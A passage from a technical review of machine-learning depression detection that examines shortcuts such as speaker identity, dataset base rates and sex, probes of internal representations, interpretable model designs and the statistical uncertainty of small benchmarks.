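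Yeh and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adversarial training, which raised accuracy on new speakers in three of their six pairs of models and lowered it in the other three. For the fine-tuned wav2vec model, accuracy rose from 58.74% to 62.36%. With familiar speakers, the same method reduced speaker identification from 90.95% to 67.25%, but accuracy on depression fell only from 97.65% to 94.78%. The network may have retained more information about identity than these figures suggest, because the speaker classifier was trained while the network was altering the vectors to make it fail, and it may miss identity information that remains in them. Training a new speaker classifier on the finished vectors would be a stricter check.

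Speaker identity cannot be removed completely if each person has only one label. If a network's vectors reveal perfectly whether a speaker is depressed, anyone who also has the list of speakers and their labels can rule out everyone in the other class. With 38 equally frequent speakers, this alone doubles the chance of naming the right one, from 1 in 38 to 2 in 38. A network that hid every trace of identity therefore could not predict depression. Quiet or slow speech causes the same conflict, because it can be both a sign of depression and a lasting trait of a particular speaker.

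*Multimodal Domain Generalization for Depression Detection* (2026) applies the method to a model that combines speech and language, treating differences between patients as differences between domains, or sources of data.

### Knowing only the dataset

Depression datasets are small, and combining them to get more data can introduce a new shortcut, even if nobody appears in both the training and test sets. If half the people in one dataset are depressed and only a tenth in another, a model can predict depression fairly well by identifying which dataset a recording came from.

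Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A Corpus-Only AUC Diagnostic for Pooled Speech-Based Depression Detection*, derived a formula for how well. ("Corpus" is another word for a dataset of recordings.) They imagine a predictor that knows only which dataset each person belongs to and gives everyone in it the same score, namely the proportion of people in that dataset who are depressed. The AUC compares every depressed person with every non-depressed one, and ties count as half. To calculate it for this predictor, let dataset *k* have *P*ₖ depressed people, *N*ₖ non-depressed people and a proportion *p*ₖ depressed, and let *P* and *N* be the totals. Then

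AUC = [Σ *P*ⱼ*N*ₖ over pairs with *p*ⱼ > *p*ₖ + ½ Σ *P*ⱼ*N*ₖ over pairs with *p*ⱼ = *p*ₖ] / (*P* × *N*)

The second sum includes each dataset paired with itself.

If two datasets each contain 100 people, with 50 depressed people in the first and 10 in the second, pooling them gives 60 depressed and 140 non-depressed people. They form 60 × 140 = 8,400 pairs of one depressed and one non-depressed person.

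- In 50 × 90 = 4,500 pairs, the depressed person is from the first dataset and the other from the second, so the predictor ranks them correctly.
- In 50 × 50 + 10 × 90 = 3,400 pairs, both people are from the same dataset. These ties count as 1,700.
- In the other 10 × 50 = 500 pairs, the ranking is wrong.

The AUC is (4,500 + 1,700) / 8,400 = 0.738, although the predictor has no information about any individual. Within either dataset, its AUC would be exactly 0.5.

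Polak and colleagues applied the formula to five datasets with 590 speakers. MPDD is a Chinese collection with separate groups of older and younger people.

| Dataset | Language | People | Depressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS, reading task | Italian | 112 | 58 (52%) |
| DAIC-WOZ | English | 141 | 41 (29%) |
| EATD | Mandarin | 162 | 30 (19%) |
| MPDD, older group | Mandarin | 87 | 11 (13%) |
| MPDD, younger group | Mandarin | 88 | 10 (11%) |

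The formula gives 0.697. A model can use this shortcut only if it can recognise the datasets, which is easy. Polak and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the dataset from six kinds of speech features, and it was right for 97.5% to 99.8% of the speakers. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right for 27.5%. Language alone would help a model considerably, since any Italian speaker in this collection has about an even chance of being labelled depressed.

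They then trained simple depression classifiers on the same features and tested them in two ways. In the pooled test, the training and test sets both included speakers from every dataset. In the held-out test, they trained the classifier on four datasets and tested it on the fifth.

| Features | AUC, pooled | AUC, held-out dataset |
|---|---|---|
| eGeMAPS | 0.629 | 0.475 |
| WavLM-Base | 0.675 | 0.467 |
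| WavLM-Base+ | 0.680 | 0.472 |
| HuBERT | 0.665 | 0.456 |
| XLS-R | 0.725 | 0.434 |
| mHuBERT-147 | 0.681 | 0.461 |

Of the six classifiers, only XLS-R had a higher pooled AUC than a hypothetical predictor that uses only which dataset a recording came from. None did better than chance on a dataset left out of its training. XLS-R had the highest AUC in the pooled test and the lowest in the held-out test, so choosing a model by its pooled score would have selected the one that did worst on new data. The eGeMAPS classifier had the lowest pooled AUC and the highest held-out AUC.

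An AUC below 0.5 means that a classifier tends to score depressed people lower than non-depressed people. This can happen if a cue points in opposite directions in different datasets. *Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize* (2026) compared four datasets and found such conflicts for 59 of 70 speech and language features. Pauses and speech rate were especially sensitive to how the researchers had recorded people. The same may be true in depression, because a long pause means something different in an interview than in a reading task. The values just below 0.5 may also be partly due to chance, since the two MPDD groups contain only 21 depressed people in total.

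A new language or microphone would also make the held-out test harder, so the gap between the two tests doesn't by itself show that the classifiers used the proportion of depressed people in each dataset. Polak and colleagues therefore made two further checks.

They shuffled the depression labels within each dataset, which kept the proportions the same but broke any link between a person's speech and label. If the classifiers could not exploit the proportions, the pooled and held-out tests should give the same result. With the three Mandarin groups, where the formula gives 0.567, the average gap was 0.003. Adding DAIC-WOZ raised the formula's value to 0.621 and the gap to 0.023. With all five datasets, the gap was 0.060. The classifiers can evidently exploit the proportions, though 0.060 is much smaller than the gaps of 0.15 to 0.29 with the real labels.

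For the other check, they left people out until 19% of the people in each dataset were depressed. The gap fell from 0.206 to 0.023 for WavLM-Base and from 0.113 to −0.032 for eGeMAPS. Leaving out a similar number of people without changing the proportions had almost no effect. This suggests that the proportions explain much more of the gap than the shuffling indicated. The two checks may differ because a classifier trained on shuffled labels also learns a lot of noise, which weakens the shortcut's effect. With this few people, the remaining gaps are uncertain by about ±0.1, so neither check shows precisely how much of the gap comes from the proportions.

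Polak and colleagues warn against subtracting the formula's value from a model's AUC, because a model may use the shortcut only partly and combine it with real signs of depression. But a high value is a reason to distrust explanations of a model trained on pooled recordings. SHAP could correctly show that a spectral feature raised the depression estimate, even though that feature mainly distinguishes Italian recordings from Chinese ones.

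### Sex as a shortcut

The same reasoning applies to any group that a voice reveals. *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features* (Bailey and Plumbley, 2020) reports that 17 of 44 women (39%) in the DAIC-WOZ training data count as depressed, compared with 14 of 63 men (22%). Feng and Chaspari's slightly different counts show the same imbalance. Applying Polak and colleagues' formula to women and men instead of datasets gives an AUC of 0.60 from sex alone. A network can usually infer sex from pitch.

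Bailey and Plumbley tested whether models used this information. They rebuilt DepAudioNet, a network that classifies spectrograms, and trained it with and without equal numbers of depressed women, non-depressed women, depressed men and non-depressed men. The smallest group had 14 people, so they reduced the others to 14. Balancing the groups lowered macro F1 from 0.627 to 0.539 with one training setting and from 0.634 to 0.549 with another. The original procedure already used equal numbers of depressed and non-depressed people, about 62 in total, so the reduction to 56 is probably too small to explain the drop.

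Bailey and Plumbley conclude that the imbalance had inflated the network's performance. Their validation data make this less certain, because 7 of 19 women and 5 of 16 men were depressed, and predicting depression from sex alone gives an AUC of only 0.53. Even if the network relied on sex, losing that cue would have lowered its score only slightly. The drop could also be partly due to chance, since only 12 of the 35 people were depressed.

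The separate scores for women and men are a clearer sign of a problem. In one setting, DepAudioNet's F1 for the depressed class was 0.62 for women and 0.28 for men before balancing, and 0.40 for women and 0.26 for men afterwards. The gap narrowed because the network did worse for women. Balancing changed the overall F1 of networks that received raw audio by no more than 0.03, but their scores for depressed men improved in all four comparisons, in one case from 0.27 to 0.60. Reporting how often each model classified women and men as depressed would show more directly whether it relied on sex.

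Sex is not a behavioural cue, even if women are more often depressed in the population a classifier will screen. A classifier that relies on sex will tend to miss depressed men and flag healthy women, and an explanation that lists "higher pitch" as a sign of depression will hide that these errors come from relying on sex.

### Tests on face video

Comparable experiments on faces are scarcer, and there seems to be no video equivalent of the test with familiar and unfamiliar speakers. The closest counterpart to the first-second test comes from *Inferring Depression and Affect from Application Dependent Meta Knowledge* (Kächele, Schels and Schwenker, 2014), an entry in the AVEC 2014 competition that used information that mostly had no obvious link to depression. They predicted BDI-II scores from one feature at a time, leaving out each person in turn for testing. The table gives the average error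 and the root mean square error, which counts large mistakes more heavily, both in BDI-II points.

| Information used | Average error | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|
| A rating of how likeable the person seems | 8.9 | 10.9 |
| Pixels of the first video frame | 9.0 | 10.7 |
| Length of the question-answering video | 9.3 | 11.2 |
| Surroundings of the recording | 10.1 | 12.0 |
| Sex | 10.2 | 12.2 |

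A single frame therefore predicted depression better than sex or surroundings did. A frame shows the person's age, clothes, background and headset, as well as one facial expression, but it can't show slowed movement or a lack of smiles over several minutes. Video length is closer to a behavioural cue because it depends on how much the person said.

Kächele and colleagues predicted depression scores for the official test videos from eight annotated properties: sex, weight, age, social status, surroundings, attractiveness, likeability and what the person talked about. The root mean square error was 9.19, compared with 10.86 for the competition's own system, which analysed the video, and the average error was 7.2 points. Expresso-AI, the video network whose heat maps highlighted headsets, had an average error of 6.6 on AVEC 2014, although perhaps not on the same test videos. So a deep network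 that processes faces may be only slightly more accurate than a model that uses these eight properties. Some of the properties are relevant to depression, however. People may find someone less likeable because they rarely smile, and what a person talks about can reveal their mood.

The AVEC data may also include the same people in both training and test videos. The competition videos come from a larger collection in which people made between one and four recordings, two weeks apart (Valstar, Schuller and colleagues, 2013, *AVEC 2013*). The 150 videos in AVEC 2013 show only 82 people (Gahalawat, Bilalpur and colleagues, 2025, *On the Validity of Head Motion Patterns as Generalisable Depression Biomarkers*), and *OpticalDR* (2024) reports 83 people in the 300 videos of AVEC 2014. According to *OpenAHBU* (2026), recordings from the same session always go into the same part of the official split,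 but this rule does not cover someone who returned for another session. If some people do appear in both training and test videos, a network could use their faces to predict their severity. Anyone with the participants' identities could check this and recalculate the published errors without the people who appear in both.

Gahalawat and colleagues used only the angles of the head, which removed much of the information about appearance. They divided the movement into five-second pieces, found 16 typical patterns among people with little or no depression, and measured how far each person's movements departed from them. On the AVEC 2013 test videos, the average error was 5.7 points. Head movement therefore seems to carry information about severity, since a model that receives only angles can't recognise what a face or a headset looks like. The model might still identify people by their habitual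 posture or the position of their camera.

A test in new settings gave less encouraging results. *Context Matters* (Bilalpur, Hinduja and colleagues, 2026) compared a deep face network with simpler models that used action units and measures of face and head movement. One dataset showed 148 mothers, half of them depressed, discussing a problem with their child. The other showed 50 patients in interviews with clinicians at the University of Pittsburgh. The researchers kept each person's recordings together when they split the data. The face network had also been trained adversarially to suppress identity information while it learned to detect action units.

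| Training data → test data | Deep network | Action units |
|---|---|---|
| Mothers → other mothers | 0.597 | 0.603 |
| Patients → other patients | 0.583 | 0.621 |
| Mothers → patients | 0.452 | 0.536 |
| Patients → mothers | 0.477 | 0.544 |

The figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for depressed and non-depressed people, so chance is 0.5. Both models performed modestly within one setting and close to chance in the other. Unlike Polak and colleagues, Bilalpur and colleagues did not isolate a shortcut. The settings differ in task, camera angle, sex of the participants and definition of depression, and a depressed mother arguing with her child may behave differently from a patient describing symptoms to a clinician.

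Bilalpur and colleagues also used the Pittsburgh data to compare how often each model detected depression and raised false alarms in men and in women. They expressed the larger discrepancy as a ratio, with 1 meaning equal treatment. The ratio was 0.74 for the deep network and 0.98 for the model using action units. The network's features may contain more information about sex, since action units describe facial movements rather than face shape. The difference between the models is uncertain because the data included only 18 men.

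These recordings could help show whether a network relies on recognising patients' faces, a question that DAIC-WOZ leaves open. Clinicians interviewed the patients up to four times during treatment, in weeks 1, 7, 13 and 21, and in 54 of the 135 sessions the patient's score was below the threshold for depression. Researchers could train a network on patients' early interviews and test it on later ones, after some of the patients had improved. A network that relied on recognising faces would keep predicting depression in patients who no longer had it.

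## Probes of internal representations and models designed to be inspected

Changing a classifier's input can show which parts of a recording it depends on, but not how it turns the recording into a score. To study that, some researchers analyse the vectors inside a network. Others build models with intermediate steps that a person can read, such as a separate score for each symptom.

### Probes and directions

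A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal vectors to find out what information they hold. To test whether a speech network represents loudness, a researcher runs it on many recordings, saves the vector *h* from one layer each time, and trains the probe to predict loudness from *h*. The network itself doesn't change. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for examining language models, notes that probes are often linear, which means that

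probe output = *w*·*h* + *b*

The weights *w* define a direction in the space of possible vectors. Moving *h* in this direction raises the probe's estimate of loudness, while moving it at right angles to *w* does not change the estimate. The classifiers that Yeh, Polak and their colleagues trained to identify speakers and datasets were also probes.

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes probes as tests of what a network represents, whether or not that affects its predictions. Suppose a depression classifier computes its score as *u*·*h*, where *h* is its internal representation and *u* is at right angles to the loudness direction *w*. A probe could then read loudness perfectly from *h*, but moving *h* along *w* would leave the depression score unchanged.

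To find out whether the network uses a direction, researchers have to change the internal vector and see whether the prediction changes. This technique is called steering, and *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) reports that researchers have used it with directions found by probes.

### Symptom vectors in Gemma-3-27B

Zhu and colleagues looked for directions that correspond to symptoms of depression in Gemma-3-27B. They collected 51 short symptom descriptions from six clinical sources, including the PHQ-9 and the DSM-5. Two psychiatrists classed 19 of these as mood, 24 as somatic (bodily symptoms such as poor sleep and tiredness), and 8 as suicidality.

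The researchers ran the model on each description. At every layer, they measured how far apart the three groups were relative to the spread within each group. Three of the eight distance measures gave the clearest usable separation at layer 21, and the other five did so at layers 35 to 40. The researchers chose layer 21 and averaged each group's internal vectors there to get three symptom vectors.

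These vectors were nearly parallel, so a text that resembled one would resemble all three. To correct for the overlap, Zhu and colleagues described each new text's average vector *c* as a mixture:

*c* ≈ *β*₁*v*(mood) + *β*₂*v*(somatic) + *β*₃*v*(suicidality)

A two-dimensional example shows why it helps to express a text's vector as a mixture of symptom vectors. Suppose the symptom vectors are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the text's vector is (1, 0), identical to the first. The dot products of the text's vector with the symptom vectors are 1 and 0.8, so the text appears to describe both symptoms. The mixture that reproduces the text's vector has coefficients of 1 and 0, which correctly identifies only the first symptom.

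The correction becomes sensitive to small errors when vectors are almost parallel. The condition number, which measures how much the calculation can magnify such errors, is 9 in this example and about 14,600 for Gemma's symptom vectors. Zhu and colleagues used a pseudoinverse, a substitute for the matrix inverse that can be computed even when vectors are exactly parallel. But when an ordinary inverse exists, the pseudoinverse is equal to it, so using the pseudoinverse doesn't reduce the sensitivity.

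They then applied the method to 423 new passages from Reddit posts, a handbook of depression and William Styron's memoir *Darkness Visible*. The table gives the median coefficients for each group of 141 passages and the share of each group that came from Reddit.

| Topic of passage | From Reddit | Mood coefficient | Somatic coefficient | Suicidality coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | 0% | −0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
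| Somatic symptoms | 62% | −0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Suicidality | 75% | −0.74 | 0.34 | 1.40 |

In each coefficient column, the passages on the matching topic have the highest median. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that the vectors generalise to new text. However, suicidality has the highest coefficient in all three rows, and the mood coefficient is negative even for passages about mood. Someone who read the first row as a patient's profile would conclude that the patient was suicidal and had no mood problems. The coefficients may help rank many passages by one symptom, but they do not give a usable symptom profile of a single passage.

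The mood coefficients also fall, and the suicidality coefficients rise, as the share of Reddit posts increases. These two vectors could therefore partly reflect the difference between books and Reddit. The somatic coefficients don't follow this trend, which makes them the most convincing of the three. Repeating the comparison with only the book passages, which include all three topics, would help separate the effect of topic from that of source.

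In a pilot experiment, descriptions from one source, a set of outcomes chosen by patients, had stood apart from all the others because they were bullet-point lists. Zhu and colleagues therefore had another language model, Claude Opus 4, rewrite every text as third-person prose, and they checked the results. Rewriting made the formats more alike but also removed "I" and "me", and they acknowledge that it may have introduced its own bias.

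They also built a single depression vector by averaging the three symptom vectors and subtracting the average vector for nine cheerful or hopeful excerpts, from sources as varied as Tolstoy and the US Constitution. They scored each text by the cosine similarity between its vector and this one. The 423 passages generally scored higher than 423 crowdsourced descriptions of happy moments (AUC 0.789).

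That is a modest result for a fairly easy task. A count of gloomy words might perform as well, but Zhu and colleagues do not report that comparison. The highest-scoring "happy" text was "Their sore throat cleared up", which suggests that the vector responds partly to illness as a topic. None of the texts was an interview with a patient. In an interview, a classifier must distinguish depressed from non-depressed people who answer the same questions, and both groups may talk about illness.

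Gemma did not estimate anyone's depression in this study, so the vectors do not explain a depression classifier's predictions. A follow-up could have Gemma rate transcripts on each PHQ-9 question, then repeat the ratings with the suicidality vector subtracted at layer 21. If only the suicidality rating fell, that would be good evidence that the model uses this vector to rate suicidality.

### Comparing the layers of a speech network

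Li, Chng and Guan (2025), in *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Depression Detection from Speech*, trained depression classifiers on individual layers of the 24-layer WavLM-Large. On the 35 development interviews of DAIC-WOZ, macro F1 ranged from 0.38 to 0.70 depending on the layer. Labelling all 35 people "not depressed" would score about 0.40. Layers 6 and 20 did comparatively well, while layers 2, 8 and 18 did badly.

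This pattern is hard to explain by where the network stores information about depression, because each layer of WavLM adds to the output of the one before, so layers 6 and 8 should share much of their information. Chance is a more likely reason for such sharp changes, because the test group was small and Li and colleagues picked the best round of training by its score on that same group. Their complete model, which combines all the layers, scored 0.81 under these conditions but only 0.576 in repeated cross-validation on all the participants. They did not cross-validate the layer comparison, and different layers might well score best if they did.

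Even if one layer reliably gave good results, that would not show which behavioural cue the model used. Li and colleagues start from the common assumption that early layers represent sound and later ones meaning, although their model can adjust this during training. *Why Pre-trained Models Fail* (2025), however, found that information about the text in WavLM was spread over early and deep layers, with peaks around layers 2 and 10, and that information specific to speech was mostly in the deeper layers. A good result at layer 20 could therefore come from a person's words, their tone or both.

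*Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech* cites a study of HuBERT in which intermediate layers worked best. To identify the cues the depression classifier relies on, researchers would have to probe each layer for pauses, loudness and particular words, remove the directions that encode them one at a time, and measure how much worse the classifier performed.

### How GPT-4 relates symptoms to one another

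Outside researchers cannot inspect the internal vectors of a commercial model such as GPT-4, but they can study patterns in its answers. *Explaining GPTs' Schema of Depression* (Ganesan, Eijsbroek and colleagues, 2024) did this with paragraphs that 955 adults in Britain and the United States wrote about whether they had been depressed in the past two weeks. The participants also filled in the PHQ-9.

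GPT-4 first scored the symptoms that a paragraph mentioned explicitly, quoting the relevant words, and then estimated the rest. On 209 paragraphs that two experts also rated, its total scores correlated at 0.81 with the experts' and 0.70 with the writers' own.

Ganesan and colleagues then measured how strongly the scores for each symptom correlated with those for the others. For seven of the nine symptoms, GPT-4's pattern was similar to the one in people's own answers. Its scores for suicidal thoughts correlated too weakly with those for the other symptoms, and its scores for psychomotor symptoms (slowed or restless movement) correlated too strongly.

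| | Suicidal thoughts | Psychomotor symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly mentioned, according to GPT-4 | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| Correlation with self-report when mentioned | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Correlation with self-report when inferred | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Score of 0 in self-report | 60% | 56% |
| Score of 0 from GPT-4 | 88% | 53% |

GPT-4 usually gave suicidal thoughts a score of 0 if the writer did not mention them. As a result, it scored only 12% of people above 0, although 40% reported such thoughts at least occasionally. People mentioned psychomotor symptoms even less often, but GPT-4 tended to infer them from the other symptoms, so its psychomotor scores rose and fell with the other scores.

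The prompt is partly responsible, because its instructions were for GPT-4 to estimate unmentioned symptoms from the severity of the mentioned ones. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the same instruction applied to suicidal thoughts, where the links were too weak, and to appetite, which writers also seldom mentioned but whose links were similar to those in self-report.

A language model may score symptoms that the patient never described. On average, only 26% of GPT-4's scores were for symptoms it found explicitly mentioned. It inferred the rest largely from low mood and loss of interest. A clinician who saw a score of 2 for poor sleep might assume the patient had described sleeping badly, when the patient had only described feeling low.

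*Leveraging large language models for automated depression screening* compared several models' scores with people's answers to each PHQ-8 question. GPT-4o was right 72% of the time about psychomotor symptoms and 49% of the time about low mood. This doesn't show that movement problems are easier to detect from words, because a model could be right most of the time by always giving 0 if most people in the sample answered 0 to the psychomotor question, as they did in Ganesan and colleagues' data.

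Ganesan and colleagues found weaker links between symptoms in GPT-5 than in GPT-4, and GPT-5's scores also agreed slightly less with self-report. Their method describes how a model's answers correlate with one another, but quite different internal computations could produce the same correlations.

### Separate models for each symptom

Some researchers try to avoid the need for such analysis by building readable steps into the model. Feng and Chaspari's vowel-based design uses one model per PHQ-8 question and adds up the eight predicted answers. Readers can see which symptoms contributed most to the total, but not how the system got from the sound to each answer.

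The symptom scores were too inaccurate to be a reliable explanation. Among the 35 development participants, the correlation between predicted and actual answers was 0.025 for feeling depressed and −0.212 for tiredness. It was above 0.2 for four of the eight questions, including appetite (0.252).

Feng and Chaspari point out that the eight predictions were about as consistent with one another as people's real answers (Cronbach's alpha was 0.886 and 0.910, respectively). But all eight models receive the same 64 numbers from a network that had already learned to classify depression. The scores could agree with one another, and most of them could have low accuracy, because all eight models are estimating overall severity. The labels "appetite" and "tiredness" would then suggest more detail than the models provide.

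A second version first chooses a severity level and then passes the recording to a model trained only on that level. Its predicted scores rose with average pitch, as the earlier vowel network's did, perhaps because of gender. They also rose with variation in pitch (a correlation of 0.223), although flat pitch is the recognised sign of depression. Gender could explain this too, because the pitch of higher voices tends to vary more in hertz.

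### Hidden Markov models

Ntalampiras (2025), in *Interpretable Probabilistic Identification of Depression in Speech*, used hidden Markov models to classify the ANDROIDS recordings. Such a model treats speech as a sequence of a few hidden states. Each state has its own typical range of sounds, and a table gives the probability of moving from one state to another at each time step. Ntalampiras trained a general model on both groups, then adapted one copy to depressed speakers and another to healthy ones. A new recording gets the label of whichever copy gives it the higher probability:

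*P*(recording | depressed model) compared with *P*(recording | healthy model)

A clinician can see how the two probabilities change during a recording and listen to the stretches that most favour one side. The transition tables are also readable. In recordings of people reading aloud, the model for depressed speakers was more likely to stay in the same state. With a 0.90 chance of staying at each 10-millisecond step, a state lasts 100 milliseconds on average; at 0.95, it lasts 200. Longer states could mean that sounds change more slowly, which would fit the slowed speech of depression, but longer silences or steady background noise could have the same effect.

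Ntalampiras calls the system "fully interpretable", but its states have no names. For the reading task, the inputs are 39 numbers: 13 MFCCs and their first and second rates of change. Each of the three states mixes 16 bell-shaped distributions over these numbers, so one model contains 3 × 16 × 39 = 1,872 averages. Few clinicians could tell from these averages what kind of speech a state describes. Ntalampiras also calls the models free of bias because the training data contained equal numbers of depressed and healthy speakers, but the two groups' recordings could still differ in, for example, room noise.

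The models' performance also depended on the speaking task. F1 on interviews fell from 0.89 to 0.70 when the model was trained on reading aloud, and F1 on reading aloud fell from 0.96 to 0.86 when it was trained on interviews.

### Attention tied to the PHQ-9

*A Cross Attention Approach to Diagnostic Explainability Using Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Dalal, Tilwani and colleagues, 2023) describes PSAT, a version of the language model BERT modified to classify Reddit posts. PSAT has nine attention blocks, one for each PHQ-9 question. Each block compares the words of a post with a list of clinical and everyday phrases related to its question. A final network combines the nine results into a prediction.

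The readable part is a map showing, for instance, which words the sleep block connected with sleep problems. How BERT processes the post before this step and how the final network uses the nine results remain opaque. The usual doubts about attention also apply to the map.

Dalal and colleagues scored the explanations by how similar the highlighted words were to the phrases on their list. PSAT scored higher than other language models, but it had the advantage of being trained with that list. The score reflects how closely an explanation resembles the PHQ-9, so it assesses plausibility rather than faithfulness.

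The published formula also does not match the reported scores, which are all positive. It multiplies each similarity by its own logarithm, so a perfect match scores 0 and a partial match scores below 0. Reversing the sign would not fix the formula, because a perfect match would still score 0.

### A graph of symptoms

PsyGAT, a system from April 2026 described in *Psychologically-Grounded Graph Modeling for Interpretable Depression Detection*, represents an interview as a chain of answers. Each answer has a vector for its meaning and a set of markers for eight categories, including hopelessness, withdrawal, tiredness or poor sleep, and positive coping. The link between one answer and the next records which markers changed:

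*e*(*t*, *t* + 1) = *p*(*t* + 1) − *p*(*t*)

where *p*(*t*) is the list of markers for answer *t*. A reader can follow the markers through the interview and disagree with any of them. But the prediction also depends on the meaning vectors and on two layers of graph attention, neither of which is readable. The experiments vary the interviewer's questions and other inputs but never remove the eight categories, so it is unclear how much the readable part contributes.

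The system also receives a "persona" label that places each interviewee in one of four types, defined partly by symptom severity. The paper does not explain how real interviewees get their labels. If whoever assigned them could see the diagnosis or the PHQ-8 score, the label would give the system a shortcut to the correct answer. Removing the label lowered macro F1 on DAIC-WOZ from 0.90 to 0.87, which is about the effect of misclassifying one more person in a group of 35.

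A separate "causal" module ranks the remarks that may have led to a particular symptom marker. It learns from human annotations after the classifier is trained and doesn't affect the prediction. It therefore explains why someone might have expressed hopelessness at a certain point, rather than why PsyGAT classified that person as depressed. Its candidate causes even include remarks made after the symptom appeared. The paper gives two figures for how often it ranks the right remark first, 46% in a table and 56% in the text, so the module's accuracy is uncertain.

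### Readability and accuracy

The four readable designs do not seem to fit the common view, described by Feng and Chaspari, that simple models are easier to understand than deep networks but less accurate. The table compares each design with the best or most relevant opaque model in the same paper.

| Readable model | Data | F1 | Opaque model | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and Chaspari, one model per symptom | DAIC-WOZ | 0.76 | Network using raw audio | 0.74 |
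| Ntalampiras, hidden Markov models | ANDROIDS, reading | 0.96 | Recurrent network | 0.84 |
| Ntalampiras, hidden Markov models | ANDROIDS, interview | 0.89 | Recurrent network | 0.85 |
| Dalal and colleagues, PSAT | CLEF e-Risk (Reddit) | 0.59 | MentalBART | 0.58 |
| Dalal and colleagues, PSAT | PRIMATE (Reddit) | 0.62 | MentaLLAMA | 0.56 |
| PsyGAT | DAIC-WOZ | 0.90 | GPT-5 | 0.76 |
| PsyGAT | E-DAIC | 0.71 | GPT-5 | 0.66 |

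The readable model scores higher in every comparison, but the comparisons favour it. Ntalampiras's models used different features from the recurrent network. PsyGAT was trained on nearly 1,000 synthetic interviews per dataset, written by a language model, while GPT-5 had no training on the task. PsyGAT scored about 0.63, well below GPT-5, when it was trained only on the real DAIC-WOZ interviews. Its main score of 0.8999 may also be an error, because the scores for the two classes, 0.8496 and 0.9302, average 0.8899.

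Better-matched comparisons give mixed results. Feng and Chaspari's eight symptom models use the output of their earlier vowel network, which scored 0.73 by itself. Splitting the prediction by symptom raised the score to 0.76, although most of the individual symptom scores were poor. In Tao and colleagues' baselines for the ANDROIDS interviews, however, the readable linear classifier scored 11 points lower than a recurrent network using the same 32 features. Chen's rule for counting diagnostic criteria also agreed less with human labels than DeepSeek's free reasoning did.

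In both of those cases, all the information used for the prediction had to pass through a simple step. PSAT and PsyGAT keep large opaque components, so information can reach the prediction without passing through anything readable. Their good scores are therefore weak evidence about how much performance a model loses when it is made readable.

*An Audio Language Model-Based Voice Concept Bottleneck Framework for Interpretable Health Assessment* provides a stricter test because its final classifier receives only 14 ratings of the voice, each from 1 to 5. The classifier still did better than models that used MFCCs, including a recurrent network. This is the best evidence here that limiting a classifier to a few readable inputs need not reduce accuracy. However, the network that produces the ratings is opaque, so a clinician can see that a voice was rated "slow" but not why.

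### Shortcuts behind a symptom score

Concept bottleneck models first predict named concepts and then use only those predictions to make the final decision. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that other information can still reach the final decision, because a number that predicts a concept can contain more than that concept.

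Suppose a model gives tired patients a fatigue score of 2.0, or 2.1 if the recording contains the hum of the clinic's air conditioning. The score still measures fatigue well, but the final classifier can use the extra 0.1 to identify the clinic. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that such leaks can occur when the concept detector and the final classifier are trained together. It tests for them by swapping in a different final classifier. A large drop in accuracy suggests that the original classifier relied on extra information that the detector had encoded in its scores.

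Limiting ratings to whole numbers makes it harder, but not impossible, for them to carry information beyond the concepts they rate. Fourteen ratings with five levels each have about 6.1 billion combinations, which is more than enough to also encode a speaker's sex or microphone. Almudévar and colleagues propose a training penalty on any information that a component holds beyond its own concept.

A symptom score can also rest entirely on a shortcut, even without a hidden code. If the depressed people in a dataset sleep badly and most of them made their recordings in the same room, a "poor sleep" model can learn to recognise the room. It will predict sleep problems fairly well within that dataset, and its name will make the shortcut harder to notice.

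Showing the evidence for each score helps when the evidence is text. *HiMA-MDD* (2026), a system in which several language-model agents score the PHQ-8 questions, quotes the person's answers as evidence for each score. For one person, it gives the depressed-mood question a 3, matching the person's own answer. In one quotation the person describes hitting rock bottom, and in the other they mention a diagnosis and doubt that the medication helps. A clinician can see that the evidence includes a mention of a diagnosis and decide whether to discount it, though the quotations do not prove which words determined the score.

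A score based on the sound of a voice can't be supported by such a quotation. Researchers could instead compare people who have the same PHQ-8 total but different answers about sleep. A model that detects sleep problems should tell them apart, but one that detects general severity or the recording room should not. Researchers could also add the same background noise to every recording and check whether the sleep score changes.

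## Benchmark comparisons and why one model's advantage is hard to explain

Papers that introduce a depression classifier usually include a table in which it scores higher than earlier ones. The test sets are so small that this difference may be due to chance, in which case no behavioural cue would explain it.

### How far a score can move by chance

Suppose a classifier labels 80% of the 47 people in the DAIC-WOZ test set correctly. With a different 47 people, the figure would probably be somewhat higher or lower. A standard formula for the 95% confidence interval, the range of true accuracies that fit such a result, is

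*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the measured accuracy and *n* the number of people. Here the interval runs from about 69% to 91%, so a rival with an accuracy of 72% might be just as good.

Scores that depend only on the depressed people, such as recall (the share of them that a model identifies), are even less certain. The DAIC-WOZ development set has only 12 depressed people, so identifying one more raises recall by about 8 percentage points.

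Kang and colleagues, who studied the timing of conversation, are among the few who published intervals for every model. They used the bootstrap, drawing 2,000 random samples of people from the test set, each as large as the original and with repeats allowed, and recalculating the score for each sample. The middle 95% of these scores form the interval. Their best system, which combined participants' words with timing, had a macro F1 of 0.669 on 45 test interviews, with an interval from 0.509 to 0.806. Timing alone scored 0.631 (0.472 to 0.771).

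Severity models have a similar problem. Danylenko and Unold trained an audio model on DAIC-WOZ, and its estimates for new speakers were off by 5.0 PHQ-8 points on average. Predicting the average training score for everyone gave an average error of 5.1. Of the five papers that met Danylenko and Unold's documentation standards, three reported test errors, which ranged from 3.66 to 5.42. A model with an error at the upper end of that range may have learned almost nothing about depression, so asking which cue it uses better than its rivals makes little sense.

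### Two models tested on the same people

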